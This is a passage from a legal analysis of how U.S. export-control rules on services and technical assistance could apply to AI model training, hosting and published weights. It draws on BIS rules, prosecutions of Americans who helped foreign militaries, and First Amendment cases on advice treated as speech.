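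That argument is weaker for her than for a company that posts weights publicly. She performs a service for a known client under contract and has learned who one of its customers is, so the government would not need to argue that publishing a file is a service. But if any work that might eventually benefit a military-intelligence unit counted as support, Americans could hardly work for any large Chinese cloud provider. BIS presumably did not intend this, since it kept a condition about the model's use instead of warning Americans against all AI work for Chinese companies.

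She cannot solve the problem by avoiding information. If the company's website advertises work for the armed forces and her manager refuses to say who ordered the model, she has reason to ask more questions. BIS repeated in the May statement that exporters may not "self-blind".

The client's chips could create a separate problem, even if all its customers are civilian. According to WilmerHale, BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had made its Ascend AI chips in violation of U.S. export controls. The EAR forbid using or servicing an item while knowing that it is connected to a violation. If the consultant tunes the model on Ascend chips, she may break that rule, and the government would not have to prove any link to weapons or intelligence.

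### The withdrawn control on model weights

Four months before the May statement, BIS had tried to control the most powerful models as items. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created list entry 4E091. Unless an exception applied, a developer would have needed a license to send the closed weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any foreign country. This requirement would have applied whether or not the developer knew of a military user.

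The exceptions were generous to American and allied companies. Gibson Dunn explains that a developer based in the United States or one of 18 allies could have sent its weights without a license to most countries, though not to China or another embargoed country, if it stored them in a sufficiently secure facility. For companies from outside the allied group, BIS would have reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial.

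BIS also claimed power over weights that had never been in the United States. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the entry covered weights produced in a foreign data center if it or one of its major components was an advanced chip or computer subject to the EAR. A model remained covered after someone fine-tuned it abroad. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would know about the rule or obey it.

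BIS exempted published weights from the control, which avoided the question of whether it could license publication. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, accepting that there was little point in restricting a closed model when foreign users could download a better one. The control would therefore have shrunk as open-weight models improved.

The AI Diffusion Rule also came close to regulating services. BIS warned cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train a model covered by the new entry created a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights illegally and that the company would have aided the violation. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This approach required no link to a weapons program, but it did require an unlawful export for the company to assist.

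BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the control on weights, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the rule were still valid. BIS kept a few of them, including a claim to control certain advanced foreign-made chips wherever they are sent.

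### The November 2026 rule on data centers

The rule that removed the entry for weights also created section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026. The section controls chips according to how a data center will use them. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

A seller must get a license once it knows that the data center will supply companies based in China or another embargoed country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate and at what precision. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used to train models in 2023 and 2024. At typical efficiency, these chips would take roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore allows ordinary business computing but not training the largest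 models.

A Chinese company might try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centers. To address this, BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a whole. Small centers connected to train one model would probably count as linked. If the company instead used separate centers to train separate, smaller models, each center could remain below the limit.

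Section 744.24 can also apply when no chips move. Under the EAR, changing an item's end use or end user within a foreign country counts as a "transfer". If a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve local banks and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese AI company, it has made a transfer and needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the center had no part in the original export. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops use to suggest products.

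In this way, BIS gained influence over a service without writing an activity rule. BIS advised in 2009 that cloud computing is outside the EAR, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows the position without entirely abandoning it. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-center deals "contestable". Operators that relied on the old advice have good reason to object to any suggestion that they broke the law.

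Controlling chips gives BIS a wider reach than controlling Americans. Section 744.6 does not bind a Malaysian company with Malaysian staff, because the company is not a U.S. person, but section 744.24 does if the company owns American chips. The new rule covers only exports and changes of use abroad, so it does not stop a data center in Virginia from renting its chips to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS direct power over remote access.

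The rule also does not restrict what people do with models. The consultant in Seattle could tune a model for her Chinese client from home without exporting a chip or changing how a foreign data center uses one. If the client trains the model in Malaysia, the data center may need a license, but the consultant's duty still depends mainly on what she knows about the model's users. Section 744.24 also does not cover an American company that offers a finished model over the internet from servers in the United States.

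### No court ruling so far

No court appears to have ruled on the 2022 chip notice or on BIS's application of section 744.6 to AI training. ECRA makes a challenge difficult because it exempts BIS's decisions from the statute companies ordinarily use to sue federal agencies. A challenger would have to bring a constitutional claim, argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, or defend itself after the government brought a case.

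The 2023 revision also made a lawsuit less likely by exempting many of the people best placed to bring one. Large American and allied toolmakers could have paid for a long case, but most of their employees no longer need a license under the notice. An American engineer at a Chinese chip plant still does, but suing would be expensive and would draw the government's attention to her work. The May 2025 statement would be even harder to challenge, since it adds no duties to those already in the regulation.

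The government has therefore never had to persuade a judge that helping make advanced chips is close enough to supporting weapons of mass destruction, or that BIS had the authority to replace Congress's "involves" with "could involve".

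## Prosecutions and penalties for giving foreign governments technical help

Courts have not tested section 744.6 on chips or AI, and BIS has mostly penalized companies for moving goods. But prosecutors have enforced two other rules that restrict activities. Under the first, the Energy Department licenses American help with nuclear work abroad, and one man went to prison for recruiting engineers. Under the second, the State Department licenses help with foreign weapons and military training. Three Americans agreed to pay almost $1.7 million under that rule over hacking systems they provided to the United Arab Emirates, and two former American pilots face charges of training Chinese airmen.

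### Allen Ho and the nuclear-assistance rule

For almost two decades Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American nuclear engineer with his own consulting company, recruited other American experts for the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Company, the largest nuclear power company in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, China General Nuclear wanted to design and make reactor components while spending less time and money on research. Ho signed contracts with engineers from the American civil nuclear industry, and he and China General Nuclear arranged their trips to China and their pay. He sought help with small modular reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors fixed inside the reactor core, and checking reactor software.

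The Atomic Energy Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2077(b), forbids anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing or developing "special nuclear material" outside the United States without authorization. The term covers plutonium and enriched uranium. A power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so the ban can apply to work on a reactor built only to generate electricity. The Energy Department's regulations, in 10 C.F.R. part 810, cover training, consulting and the transfer of technical data. They authorize much of this work in advance for listed countries. China is not listed, so Ho needed specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy, which he never had.

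Prosecutors therefore did not have to connect Ho's work to a nuclear weapon. Under section 744.6, they would have needed evidence that he knew the reactor work might assist a nuclear explosive device, which would have been hard to find in a civil power program. Congress had already decided that reactor technology is close enough to weapons for the government to license help with all of it, but it has made no such decision about AI. Part 810 is also clearer than section 744.6 about published material, because it expressly exempts publicly available information and the results of fundamental research.

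In April 2016 a grand jury indicted Ho, his company and the Chinese company for conspiring to break the nuclear-assistance rule. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Ho was also charged with conspiring to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government. On the nuclear charge, the government had to prove that he agreed with others to provide the help, that nobody had authorized it, and that he acted willfully, which in criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. It did not have to prove that he passed on a secret or shipped anything.

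Ho pleaded guilty to the nuclear charge in January 2017. He faced up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Federal Times' *Engineer pleads guilty to conspiracy to build Chinese reactors* (2017). That August a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. CNN (2017) called the case rare for the Justice Department. Because Ho pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how remote a person's help can be and still count as "indirect" participation.

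### Hacking systems for the United Arab Emirates

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had worked for American intelligence agencies or the military before working in the Emirates. The program they joined there, Project Raven, began lawfully, with an American contractor, CyberPoint, running it under a technical assistance agreement that the State Department had approved in January 2014. Late in 2015 an Emirati company called DarkMatter took over the program. Some of the American staff left, and others, including these three, stayed.

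CyberPoint had told them that they would need a new agreement to keep working. Lawfare reports that neither they nor DarkMatter obtained one, and that the charges concerned only their time at DarkMatter. According to SecurityWeek, they were senior managers there and provided hacking and intelligence-gathering systems that the company used to break into computers in the United States and other countries.

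They needed permission because the State Department's arms regulations, ITAR, require a license for a "defense service". This includes training foreign military forces and helping foreign persons to design, build, repair or use a defense article (an item on the U.S. Munitions List). The rule covers help that Americans give abroad, even when the recipient is not an adversary. The Emirates were a U.S. security partner, and the State Department had approved the earlier arrangement, but that approval no longer covered the work after the employer changed.

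In 2021, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the three men with "knowingly and willfully" conspiring to furnish defense services from December 2015 to November 2019. At a trial, prosecutors would have had to show that the systems were defense articles, that the men had helped foreign persons with them and that they had no license. CyberPoint's warning was strong evidence of willfulness because it made it hard for the men to claim they didn't know about the requirement. Prosecutors had similar evidence against John Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor whose university had warned him before he shared arms-related research with foreign students.

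The case never went to trial. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, the men admitted the facts, and prosecutors promised to drop the charges after three years if they kept to its terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, amounts based on what each had earned from the Emirati company. They had 60 days to resign from any work for the Emirates' intelligence, police or military bodies, and they agreed never to work for them again or seek another U.S. security clearance.

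For the three-year term, each defendant also needed approval before taking a job that involved hacking techniques. The agreement counted paid conference talks, memoirs and film deals as employment. The defendants accepted that restriction to avoid a trial, but BIS could not defend a similar restriction on the public by citing their consent.

SecurityWeek reports that the Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind. But the agreement is weak support for a broad activity control, because the men also faced a second charge, conspiring to commit computer fraud and access-device fraud. Breaking into American computers is a crime whether or not the State Department has licensed the person who does it. Prosecutors would have no second charge of that kind against a company that only sells access to a lawful AI model.

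### Training Chinese military pilots

Daniel Duggan, a former U.S. Marine Corps pilot, moved to Australia in 2002 and later became an Australian citizen. American prosecutors allege that between 2009 and 2012 he trained Chinese military pilots in South Africa, including in aircraft carrier takeoffs and landings. He denies the charges. *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (Stellios, 2026) lists four counts: conspiracy to violate the Arms Export Control Act and defraud the United States, two violations of that act, and conspiracy to launder money. Each of the last three carries up to 20 years in prison.

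Prosecutors say that the flying lessons were an unlicensed defense service under ITAR, the regulations that implement the Arms Export Control Act. They would have to prove that Duggan trained military pilots, that he had no license and that he knew his conduct was unlawful. ITAR applies to U.S. persons wherever they are, and WBUR (2024) reports that Duggan gave up his U.S. citizenship. The date he did so could affect whether ITAR still applied to him during some of the lessons.

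Australian police arrested Duggan in October 2022, and a magistrate found him eligible for extradition in May 2024. The attorney general approved his surrender that December. Duggan then argued that Australia could extradite him only if the training had been a crime in both countries when he allegedly did it. The Australian offenses the United States relied on date from 2018, at least five years after the alleged training. In April 2026, Justice Stellios held that the treaty does not require the conduct to have been a crime in Australia at the time, and dismissed his challenge.

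Duggan's family announced a further appeal, according to The Nightly's *Pilot Daniel Duggan appeals decision to extradite him to US*. On December 4, 2026, officials took him from prison to Sydney airport, but a new lawsuit stopped the extradition. Noovo Info's *L'Australie bloque l'extradition d'un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026) reports that he now argues Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline to remove him. A judge barred the attorney general from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on December 11. He is back in prison, and no American court has tried him.

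His case shows a practical limit on any rule that applies to Americans abroad. Australia could consider extradition because its own law now punishes similar military training. If a new U.S. rule made it a crime to help a foreign company train an AI model, and an American did that work in a country with no such offense, U.S. prosecutors might be unable to bring her to trial until she came home.

In February 2026 federal agents in Indiana arrested Gerald Brown, a former U.S. Air Force major, soon after he returned from more than two years in China. Brown had taught American pilots on F-35 fighter simulators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested for Providing Defense Services* (2026) says he began arranging a contract to train Chinese military pilots around August 2023. He allegedly answered questions about the U.S. Air Force for three hours on his first day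 in China.

Brown's own words could help prosecutors prove the charges, which are still only allegations. The complaint alleges that his résumé gave his objective as "Instructor Fighter Pilot" and that he wrote of the chance to "fly and instruct fighter pilots again!" If the messages are genuine, they are good evidence that he knew whom he would be teaching. They do not prove that he knew he needed a license, which prosecutors would have to establish separately to show willfulness.

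Both pilots allegedly dealt with Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to conspiring to hack American defense contractors. According to Noovo Info, emails sent to Su drew investigators' attention to Duggan. Cases about activities such as flying lessons depend heavily on messages like these, because a lesson leaves no customs declaration and investigators need some other record of what the American agreed to do.

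### BIS penalties

BIS appears to have published no penalty that rests on section 744.6(b) alone, so companies have no settlement showing how it applies the word "support." BIS may still have used the rule to warn people off or to refuse licenses, and many Americans have presumably obeyed it.

The January 2026 Exyte settlement penalized conduct other than exporting, but the case still involved goods. Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, caused unlicensed transfers within China to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Exyte investigated the transactions itself and reported them to BIS. It then admitted the violations and agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*.

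BIS could penalize Exyte for transfers within a single country without showing that Exyte was a U.S. person, but the goods had to be subject to the EAR. If Exyte's engineers had only given SMIC advice that contained no controlled technology, the Entity List would not have required a license. The 2022 chip notice might still have applied to any American engineers who serviced the equipment.

Other recent penalties are also for goods. Coastal, an American supplier, sold about $400,000 of brushes to two SMIC units without a license and agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*. The brushes were not on the Commerce Control List. BIS alleged that Coastal either had no formal compliance procedures or did not know that it needed a license. Neither would excuse a civil violation, though ECRA lets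 BIS consider a violator's culpability when setting the penalty, according to Federal Register (2024).

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$252 Million Penalty Highlights Consequences of Misunderstanding Regulations* describes a far larger case, which led to the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. An American maker of chip equipment sent partly assembled machines to South Korea to be finished before they went to a Chinese customer on the Entity List. The company allegedly confused customs rules with export rules.

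The case against VTA, the American subsidiary of a Vietnamese company, came closer to meeting the requirements of section 744.6. BIS said that VTA had sent goods to its parent knowing that some of them would support a Vietnamese defense program. According to JD Supra, the penalty was $1,869,372, with $200,000 suspended if VTA complied with the settlement, which also required it to employ a director of trade compliance for at least two years. BIS still based its case on exports, although it had proof of knowledge and a military purpose.

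BIS has good reasons to prefer export cases to support cases. A shipment leaves invoices and customs records, while the best evidence of a service may be in a foreign agency's files. BIS can also penalize many unlicensed exports without proving what the exporter knew, whereas most support cases require proof of knowledge. And some of the most serious cases, such as Duggan's, fall under other departments' licensing rules.

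The lack of penalties does not make the rule unenforceable. But in a case about AI, BIS would be asking a judge to apply "support" to a company that publishes a file or runs a chatbot, and it could not cite an earlier case in which it had penalized an ordinary consultant.

### Applying the cases to a company with millions of users

Only the Ho and Emirati cases have ended, both by agreement. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, so the features these cases share suggest what the government can prove, and some may not be legal requirements.

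In each case the government could name the foreign recipient. Ho worked for a Chinese state company, the three hackers for an Emirati company that served its government, and the pilots allegedly for the Chinese military. The recipient would also be known if an AI company signed a contract with a foreign defense ministry. But most users of a hosted model open an account online, and a military-intelligence officer can give a false name or buy access through a reseller. The company then cannot tell that it is serving a listed user.

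That may change after the service begins, for example if the company's security staff trace a group of accounts to a Chinese military-intelligence unit. The company then has a named recipient, and if it keeps the accounts open, it is in much the same position as the Americans who stayed at DarkMatter after CyberPoint's warning. It can protect itself by closing the accounts.

A company that has posted its weights has no such remedy if it learns a week later that the same unit has downloaded a copy. But the company is harder to prosecute for posting them, because the government has to prove what the company knew at the time.

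This gives companies that host models a reason not to investigate their users closely, because the more they investigate, the more likely they are to learn something that makes further service illegal. Even with the EAR's rule against willful blindness, a company that ignored a report from its own investigators would be easier to prosecute than one that had never hired any.

Payment is less important legally. Section 744.6 covers any service, and ITAR covers furnishing assistance, whether or not the recipient pays. The government has also prosecuted people for help they gave outside a job, including Virgil Griffith, who faced a sanctions case after speaking at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. Payment is mainly useful as evidence. A contract identifies the customer and describes the work, and a bank transfer can support a separate charge, such as the money-laundering count against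 Duggan. SBS's *Former top gun pilot facing extradition to US claims ASIO knew* reports that he allegedly earned about $100,000.

A subscription to a hosted model proves that the company served someone, but a card payment through a reseller does little to identify the customer. A free download involves no payment and often no account. Charging nothing would not by itself be a defense for the company, but prosecutors would lack the records they usually use to build a case.

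Proving knowledge means showing both that defendants knew whom they were helping and that they knew the law. The defendants in these cases knew whom they were helping, or allegedly did, so their knowledge of the law was harder to prove. A large AI company employs export lawyers and could not easily claim ignorance of the law, but it could much more plausibly say that it did not know who was using its model. General awareness that some foreign army probably has an account would be much weaker proof of knowledge than Brown's alleged messages about the pilots he was going to teach.

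BIS could make willfulness easier to prove by sending the company an is-informed letter. If the letter named a customer, the company would know from the day the letter arrived that it needed a license to serve that customer, and continuing without one would look willful. A letter that only described the model as dangerous would tell the company about a license requirement but would not identify anyone the company was helping.

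The defendants also worked, or allegedly worked, on problems particular to their foreign clients. A general-purpose model does this only when a user asks. If a Chinese air force mechanic asks a hosted model how to repair a fighter engine and gets a useful answer, the government could argue that the developer has assisted in the repair of a defense article. The developer would reply that it did not know about the question and had given the mechanic the same tool as everyone else. It could not say this if it had tuned the model on the air force's maintenance manuals and sent engineers to install it. That would be a familiar kind of unlicensed technical help, even if anyone could download the original weights for free.

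## When the forbidden help consists of speech

Some technical help is only advice, and an American who gives it can invoke the First Amendment. The government can respond that it is regulating assistance to a foreign power and that the words are incidental, but the Supreme Court has twice refused to treat advice as conduct merely because the law that forbids it also covers other things. The government can still win, usually by showing that the speaker was helping a particular foreign recipient and that the help was dangerous.

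### Edler and the Justice Department opinions

The theory that technical advice is conduct draws heavily on an arms case from the 1970s. Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French firm technical help with tape wrapping, a manufacturing technique. The State Department refused to license the help, but the company provided it anyway. A trial court fined the company $25,000. According to Judge Ely's opinion in the appeal, Vernon Edler received a suspended two-year sentence on condition that he spend ten weekends in custody.

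In 1978 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the arms export rules too broadly. According to the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), the appeals court held that the rules could cover only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific articles on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the rules applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Read this way, the court held, the rules controlled "the conduct of assisting foreign enterprises" and did not interfere with protected speech.

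The 1981 document is an opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The office had first examined the problem in 1978, when the President's science adviser asked about State Department restrictions on cryptography research. It found that the rules required licenses for so much ordinary discussion that they were presumptively unconstitutional as a prior restraint. It thought the rules might be constitutional if the State Department adopted precise standards and had to justify each refusal promptly before a judge.

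By 1981 the State Department had narrowed its rules but had not added review by a judge. The office therefore asked which communications the department could require a license for without that review. It saw no First Amendment obstacle to requiring one when an American arranges to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use a technology. It thought courts would probably also accept the requirement for sales material that contained technical data. But it objected to requiring licenses from people with no connection to a foreign enterprise, such as a university lecturer who has reason to believe that someone may take her information abroad and use it to make arms. It described the difference as one "between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing".

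Payment does not determine whether speech can require a license. The office noted that authors keep their constitutional protection when they sell their books. A consultant can need a license because she has agreed to help a foreign enterprise, whether or not she is paid.

The office acknowledged a gap in this reasoning. Speech ordinarily loses protection when it is part of a crime, as when someone tells a bank robber how to open the safe. But a French company that makes weapons in France breaks no American law. The office thought this did not matter, because the United States has a compelling interest in stopping the spread of sensitive technology and can control only the Americans who help spread it.

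Later that month the Department of Justice reviewed proposed changes to the EAR, the civilian rules that BIS now runs. It warned that a court would probably strike down the provisions on technical data as too broad. Under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, it said, a court was likely to uphold a licensing system only if the system was limited to exports that would probably cause grave harm. A law that punished people after the fact could cover much more. On that view, a court would be more likely to uphold a law that made certain help a crime than one that required Americans to get permission from BIS before they spoke.

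Neither opinion binds a court, but both are the executive branch's own analysis, and they undercut any claim that the government has always regarded technical speech as mere conduct.

### Training for terrorist organizations

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a law that makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups the State Department has designated as terrorist organizations. Support includes money and weapons, but also training, expert advice and services. The plaintiffs, among them a human-rights organization and a retired judge, wanted to support only the peaceful activities of the Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Their plans included teaching the Kurdish group "how to use humanitarian and international law to peacefully resolve disputes" and how to petition the United Nations. They sued without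 waiting to be prosecuted.

The government argued that the law regulated conduct and that the lenient *O'Brien* test for expressive conduct should apply. The Court disagreed because the plaintiffs wanted only to communicate, and what they said determined whether they broke the law. The law forbade them to teach a "specific skill" but allowed them to pass on general knowledge. The Court therefore required more than *O'Brien*'s intermediate scrutiny. It did not name the test it used, but it has since described it as strict scrutiny.

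The government won anyway, by six votes to three. The majority accepted that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence, make the group look legitimate and damage relations with allies who were fighting it. It deferred to Congress, which had found that any contribution to such groups facilitates their crimes, and to a State Department official who had testified to the same effect. It did not require proof that lessons in international law had ever led to an attack. Justice Breyer, writing for the dissenters, thought the government had not justified a ban on teaching peaceful advocacy. He would have required it to show that the speaker knew or intended that her help would further terrorism.

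The ban applied only to people who worked under a group's direction or in coordination with it, so anyone could still write in the group's favor independently. The Court based this distinction partly on the statute's wording, which forbids a service *to* a terrorist organization and so implies some connection between the service and the organization. The Court said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be valid, even if the speech benefited terrorists, or that Congress could apply the same ban to help for domestic organizations.

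Section 744.6 forbids services that an American knows "may assist or benefit" a listed user, but it does not say that the service must be provided "to" that user. A court could still hold that "service" implies coordination, as the Supreme Court did with the terrorism statute. That would support the view that posting a file for everyone is not a service to any one agency. If the court instead read "benefit" literally, the rule would restrict the independent speech that the Supreme Court was careful to leave alone.

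### Virgil Griffith in Pyongyang

The Humanitarian Law Project plaintiffs sued before giving their lessons, whereas the government charged Virgil Griffith after he had given his talk, which he said contained nothing new.

Griffith, an American, worked in Singapore for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. In April 2019 he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea, although the State Department had refused him permission to travel there. According to the Department of Justice, two European organizers had planned the event to benefit North Korea. Griffith said he gave about 100 North Koreans basic information that anyone could have found through Google about blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Prosecutors said that the North Koreans had approved the topics beforehand and that much of the discussion concerned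 money laundering and evading sanctions. The Department of Justice also said that Griffith and others answered specific questions from the audience, which included people he understood to be government employees.

Prosecutors charged Virgil Griffith with conspiring to provide "services" to North Korea in violation of the sanctions law, IEEPA. Griffith argued that he had provided no service because North Korea had not paid him. In *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, the federal trial judge, Castel (2021), refused to dismiss the charge. Castel followed an earlier appeals decision on the Iran sanctions, which treated useful labor as a service whether or not anyone pays for it.

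Castel assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the sanctions passed. The threat from North Korea gave the government a compelling interest. He thought the rules were narrow because they concerned a single country, exempted existing information, allowed people to apply for a license and, in a criminal case, required proof of willfulness. Alternatively, he held that speech about cryptocurrency was only a subordinate part of the service, so a court could review the restriction less strictly.

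Castel's ruling may not extend to friendlier countries. Another judge in the same court had recently blocked sanctions that would have stopped American lawyers from assisting the International Criminal Court (ICC). Castel distinguished that case partly because the United States had supported some of the ICC's investigations, whereas any service to North Korea arguably harmed American interests. A ban on advising a Chinese military-intelligence unit resembles the North Korean sanctions. But BIS's unadopted 2024 proposal would also have covered the intelligence agencies of countries that the United States often works with, such as the United Arab Emirates. The government would have a harder time arguing that all help to those agencies was harmful.

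Griffith later pleaded guilty to the conspiracy, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Citizen Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Assist North Korea*, so no jury decided whether the talk went beyond public information. In April 2022 Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the department's *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*.

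The case is also weaker authority on pure speech than it first appears. Prosecutors alleged a conspiracy lasting 15 months, and Castel said other evidence might prove it even if the talk was lawful. Griffith had written to a colleague that setting up an Ethereum node, a computer that runs the network's software, would "help them circumvent the current sanctions on them". After the conference, he pursued plans to move cryptocurrency between the two Koreas and tried to recruit other Americans. Someone who only gave a lecture could argue that her case is different for those reasons.

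### The exemption for informational materials

Griffith's other defense relied on the Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of publications, films and other "informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to information in any format or medium. Griffith argued that the exemption covered a talk made up entirely of public information.

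OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, takes a narrower view. Its regulation exempts only material "fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions" and does not exempt business consulting. In a case about Iran, another federal appeals court distinguished widely circulated standard materials from "bespoke" ones. A chemistry textbook is therefore exempt, but a chemist who uses it to solve a client's problem may be providing a service. Prosecutors said Griffith drew diagrams on a whiteboard and took questions, so his presentation would have been new material even if every fact in it was old.

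Castel accepted OFAC's reading as permissible under *Chevron* deference, a rule under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024. A defendant could now ask a judge to decide independently whether Congress meant to protect a live explanation of public facts, though the judge might well agree with OFAC.

Openly published model weights fit the exemption fairly well, because the file is complete before anyone downloads it and is the same for everyone. A hosted model writes each reply on request for a particular user, so under OFAC's reading the reply looks closer to consulting than to a book. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a company suing over the June 2026 order against Anthropic has argued that model outputs are informational materials. That argument would be harder to sustain if the court adopted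 OFAC's "fully created" test.

The exemption may not help an American who gives advice if BIS brings the case, because ECRA adopts it only for exports of items. IEEPA also excludes from the exemption some material that export-control law restricts to prevent the spread of weapons.

### TikTok and the Colorado counselor

Two recent Supreme Court decisions have different implications for a government that wants to regulate services. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing, updating or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The law restricted services, but in effect it would have closed a platform where about 170 million Americans watched and published videos.

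The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government's reason, to stop China from collecting data about the app's users, was unrelated to the content of the videos. It deferred to Congress's prediction about that danger. The justices had heard the case only a week earlier and stressed that their decision was narrow.

The government could cite *TikTok* for the principle that a rule based on a foreign adversary's control is not automatically a rule about content. The principle helps the government most when the danger does not come from what anyone says. It would help less if BIS stopped an American from advising a foreign laboratory on how to train a model, because BIS would be concerned about what the laboratory learned from her.

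The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is less helpful to the government. Colorado forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. The lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, so they applied the most lenient form of review.

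The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It did not matter whether the law mostly concerned physical treatments, because Chiles only spoke. "The First Amendment is no word game", Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority, warning that if talk therapy could count as conduct, a government could say the same of teaching. Justice Jackson replied in dissent that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether" but treating minors as a licensed professional (quoted in Stohr, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban*).

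The majority described two situations in which a law restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct. In one, the speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct. In the other, the law forbids some expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires can apply to a person who burns a flag in protest.

This makes the gap in the Office of Legal Counsel's 1981 reasoning harder to ignore. A foreign laboratory that trains a model in its own country usually breaks no American law, so an American's advice to it is not tied to separate unlawful conduct in the ordinary sense. Castel's alternative holding has a similar problem, because he treated the spoken part of a service as subordinate to the service. A court could still accept these arguments in foreign affairs, which *Chiles* did not concern, but the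 government would be unwise to rely on them alone.

*Chiles* does not, however, make activity controls invalid. Colorado allowed counselors to express one view and forbade the opposite one, which courts treat as an especially serious First Amendment violation. Section 744.6 does not favor any opinion. The Supreme Court in *Chiles* also relied on *Humanitarian Law Project*, which rejected the government's argument that the law at issue regulated only conduct but still ruled for the government.

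### The argument for activity controls

The government's first argument for applying an activity rule to advice is that the rule regulates assistance. That is a fair description of section 744.6 as a whole, since it covers freight, finance and repairs as well as speech. But after *Chiles*, a court has to look at how the rule applies to the person in the case. If she has only spoken, the rule's coverage of other activities will not help the government much.

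The government could then argue that the rule is content-neutral because it depends on who receives the help. This is plausible for the prohibition on supporting military intelligence, which covers any service to a listed unit, whatever the subject. It is less convincing for weapons, because whether advice supports a missile program depends on the subject of the advice. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the recipients were also on a list, yet the Court found the restriction content-based because it depended on what the plaintiffs taught. A judge might also find a content-based purpose because BIS defended the rule by citing the danger of particular knowledge.

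Another claim is that advice becomes part of the recipient's dangerous work. *Edler* supports this claim when an American has agreed to help a foreign firm with a military product. The objection from *Chiles* is that the foreign work usually does not violate American law. The claim also weakens as the connection between the advice and the dangerous work becomes more remote, as when an engineer improves a commercial model that a military customer may one day use.

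If the court applied strict scrutiny, the government would argue that it has a compelling interest in keeping a rival's military from gaining dangerous capabilities, and that it restricts only direct help to that military. This is its best argument, and the result in *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that it can succeed. But in that case the Court had a specific finding from Congress that any contribution to the groups was harmful, and Congress has made no such finding about advice on AI. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel thought that Congress's judgment would carry special weight, and it advised the State Department to seek "clear and specific legislative authority" for its rules on technical data. BIS has some authority of that kind, because Congress named foreign military intelligence services in ECRA as a subject for activity controls, but naming them does not amount to a finding that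 all help to them is harmful.

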